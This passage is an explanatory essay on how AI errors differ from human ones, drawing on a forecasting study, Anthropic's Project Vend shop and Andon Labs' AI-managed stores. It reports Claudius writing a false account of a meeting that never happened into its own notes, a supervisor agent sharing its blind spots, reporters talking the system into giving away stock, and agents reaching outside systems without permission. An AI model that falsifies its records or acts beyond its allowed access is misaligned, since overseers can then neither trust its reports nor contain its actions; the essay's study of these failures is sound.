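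Khaitan and colleagues came closest to testing Juggins's claim about the edge of ability. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open problems it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and to give a probability for each. They later excluded 13 because someone had already solved them or the wording was faulty. The model worked on the problems for up to three weeks, with access to the internet and other copies of itself, and solved nine of the remaining 87.

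| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's forecasts implied that it would solve about 54 problems. Their Brier score was 0.351, much worse than the roughly 0.093 that a constant forecast of 10% would have scored. But the forecasts ranked the problems fairly well. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher forecast about 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

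A standard formula separates these two abilities:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + unpredictability of the outcomes.

For the five bands in the table, it gives roughly 0.27 − 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.35. Nearly all of the avoidable penalty comes from the size of the probabilities. People can easily correct that part with a log of earlier predictions, by replacing a stated 80% with the success rate in the same band. The correction would be crude here because that band contains only eight problems, and some of the problems had closely related solutions.

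Khaitan and colleagues report that the model often mistook a plausible reduction of a problem for a full proof. Its solution to the one problem it rated at 90% depended on a set of inequalities that it never managed to prove. Mathematicians make this mistake too, and the researchers note that people can spend years on problems they wrongly expect to solve. But the researchers did not record what experts thought of the same 87 problems, so we cannot tell from the study which failures would have surprised experts as well.

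### Checks designed for human mistakes

People already have many ways to catch one another's mistakes. Schneier and Sanders mention casinos that rotate their dealers, hospitals that mark the correct limb before surgery, and double-entry bookkeeping. These checks work because we know roughly when people go wrong. Mistakes cluster at the edge of a person's knowledge, become more frequent when the person is tired, and often come with an admission of ignorance.

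Schneier and Sanders argue that language models make different mistakes from people. The mistakes occur at seemingly random times and on any subject, and a model expresses as much confidence when it is wrong as when it is right. Someone who uses a model for business advice has to make sure that it understands what makes a product profitable and also that it "won't forget what money is". Checks that concentrate on difficult cases would miss errors like that.

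They wrote this in January 2025, and parts of it now look too strong. Kim and colleagues found that models make many of the same mistakes, so their errors are not simply random. Khaitan and colleagues' results show that a model's confidence can contain some information even when it is far too high. But the general warning still holds, and the shops described below provide several examples.

Schneier and Sanders suggest two remedies. One is to train models to make more human-like mistakes, for example by penalising unintelligible errors more heavily. This would make ordinary supervision easier, but it would be a bad idea for anyone looking for collective blind spots, because the closer a system's errors are to ours, the less we can learn from its disagreements with us. The other remedy is to build new checks, such as asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words and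 combining the answers. This is practical with models, though people would not put up with it. But combining answers, like taking a vote, leaves any errors that the model shares with us.

If Schneier and Sanders are right that a model's peculiar mistakes are scattered, that scatter would help the analysts in step 6. A false belief inherited from textbooks should produce failures on one subject, and these would stand out among unrelated failures.

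### A shop run by a model

Anthropic's *Project Vend* is a detailed record of an AI system's mistakes in an ordinary business. In spring 2025, the company and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems for safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work.

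Claudius found suppliers for unusual products and refused requests for harmful ones, but it lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, Claudius bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

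Most of these mistakes were easy to notice. The shop's balance fell, and customers pointed out several problems. One told Claudius that it was charging $3 for a drink that employees could take free from the fridge beside the shop. Another asked why it offered a discount to Anthropic employees when they made up nearly all of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again. Pointing out a mistake was not enough to correct it, because the system did not reliably stick to the correction.

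On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. The next morning it said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that it had no body. Claudius then wrote in its notes that it had met with Anthropic's security team and been told that the whole thing was an April Fool's joke. No such meeting had taken place. If those notes had been the only record of outcomes, it would have contained a false explanation for the failure, which is a good reason to keep such records out of the system's control.

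### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (December 2025), describes newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, check prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also instructed it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic considers the required checks among the most effective changes, and compares them to the procedures organisations use to avoid repeating mistakes.

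Anthropic also gave Claudius a supervisor, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, which acted as "CEO", set targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects the shop made money in spite of this supervisor. The case is a practical example of two judges making the same mistakes, since both agents ran on the same underlying model and, the company says, shared many "deficiencies and blind spots".

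The two agents also failed together when an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both were ready to agree when another employee told them that a 1958 American law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts. Anthropic later let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the system, and according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters persuaded it to give away its entire stock.

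Some of these failures revealed human mistakes. Anthropic blamed many of the early errors on the tools and instructions it had provided, and suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too generous to customers. Claudius had also discovered an error in its instructions, which described the messaging service Slack as email. And the people who expected a supervisor to impose discipline were apparently wrong. But other people could easily have avoided each of these errors. Managers know that a shop needs to record its costs, and at least one employee knew the law on onions.

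Project Vend did not reveal a collective blind spot, and it was poorly suited to finding one. Neither report includes forecasts from Claudius or from experienced shopkeepers, so we cannot sort Claudius's failures into the four outcomes. Running a shop from an office fridge is also unlikely to expose a false belief about business that everyone holds.

### Mistakes that the staff can see

Andon Labs has since given AI agents larger businesses to run. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop with a three-year lease, a $100,000 budget and two human employees, managed by Luna, an agent based on Claude. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna forgot to schedule anyone for the opening day and had to find someone at the last minute. In August Luna dismissed a worker who had been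 late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote, and that someone had to remind it.

A similar agent called Mona manages a café in Stockholm. Willison (2026) relays in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that it ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The staff displayed its odder purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

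The baristas' shelf is an informal log of mistakes, but it holds only purchases that looked wrong to them. If Mona had ordered something because of a false belief that every barista shares, the order would have looked sensible and gone into the kitchen. Incident reports that depend on somebody noticing an error likewise record cases in which the system was wrong and people were right, but largely miss those in which both were wrong.

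### From simulation to larger trials

Andon Labs started with Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business, then moved to the office fridge and later to a shop with employees. Anyone who monitors a system for shared errors could also increase its exposure to the world in stages, and decide at each stage whether it is safe to continue.

Simulation is inexpensive, and a system's mistakes there hurt nobody. It can show that a system forgets its own policies or agrees to bad contracts. But a simulation also contains its programmers' errors. If they wrongly blamed leaf curl on dry soil, their simulated greenhouse would reward extra watering every time. Anthropic also found that a simulation could not prepare it for the variety of situations that real customers created.

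The next stage is a small trial that people can reverse, such as changing the water in one bed. This is the first stage at which an outcome can show that both the system and its designers are wrong. A small trial can easily miss rare harms. If 30 trials produce no serious harm, the true rate could still be nearly 10%, because at that rate 30 harmless trials in a row would happen about 5% of the time (0.905³⁰). With 3,000 harmless trials, the same reasoning limits the rate to about 0.1%. A short trial also misses slow effects. People must also judge beforehand whether an action is reversible, and if they share a false belief about its effects, they may discover too late that they cannot undo it.

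Larger trials can detect small effects. A one-year pilot with 100 women in each group, for example, would almost certainly have missed the extra heart disease among women taking hormones. But a large trial exposes many people to whatever mistake it is meant to find, and its results may not apply to people it left out. It also measures only the outcomes its designers chose.

Each stage needs a *stopping rule*, a condition that ends or pauses the trial. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers expect a serious side effect in 2% of people and agree to pause if at least three of the first 20 have it. If the true rate is 2%, the rule will cause a false alarm less than 1% of the time. If the true rate is 20%, they will pause about 79% of the time. But if it is 5%, they will pause only about 8% of the time, so they would also need a rule for the next stage. They have to set these rules before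 they see any results, because people who believe in a treatment can usually find a reason to continue.

A stopping rule can also end a trial just as it becomes informative. Suppose the greenhouse system has to stop after five failed treatments for leaf curl. The safe response is to stop watering, but if people also stop recording results and retrain the system, they may lose their best evidence that the textbooks are wrong. They should keep measuring the plants and give some of them a different treatment, changing one thing at a time, which can show what caused the failures.

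All of this assumes that a small trial stays small. In 2026 several laboratories reported that AI agents they were testing had reached outside systems without permission, so learning from a system's mistakes can harm people who never agreed to take part. Andon Labs reduces one such risk by employing Luna's staff itself and guaranteeing their pay. People are much harder to protect when nobody knows in advance that a trial will affect them. If a system can act over the internet, researchers therefore need to test the barriers around a trial before relying on its small size to keep it safe.
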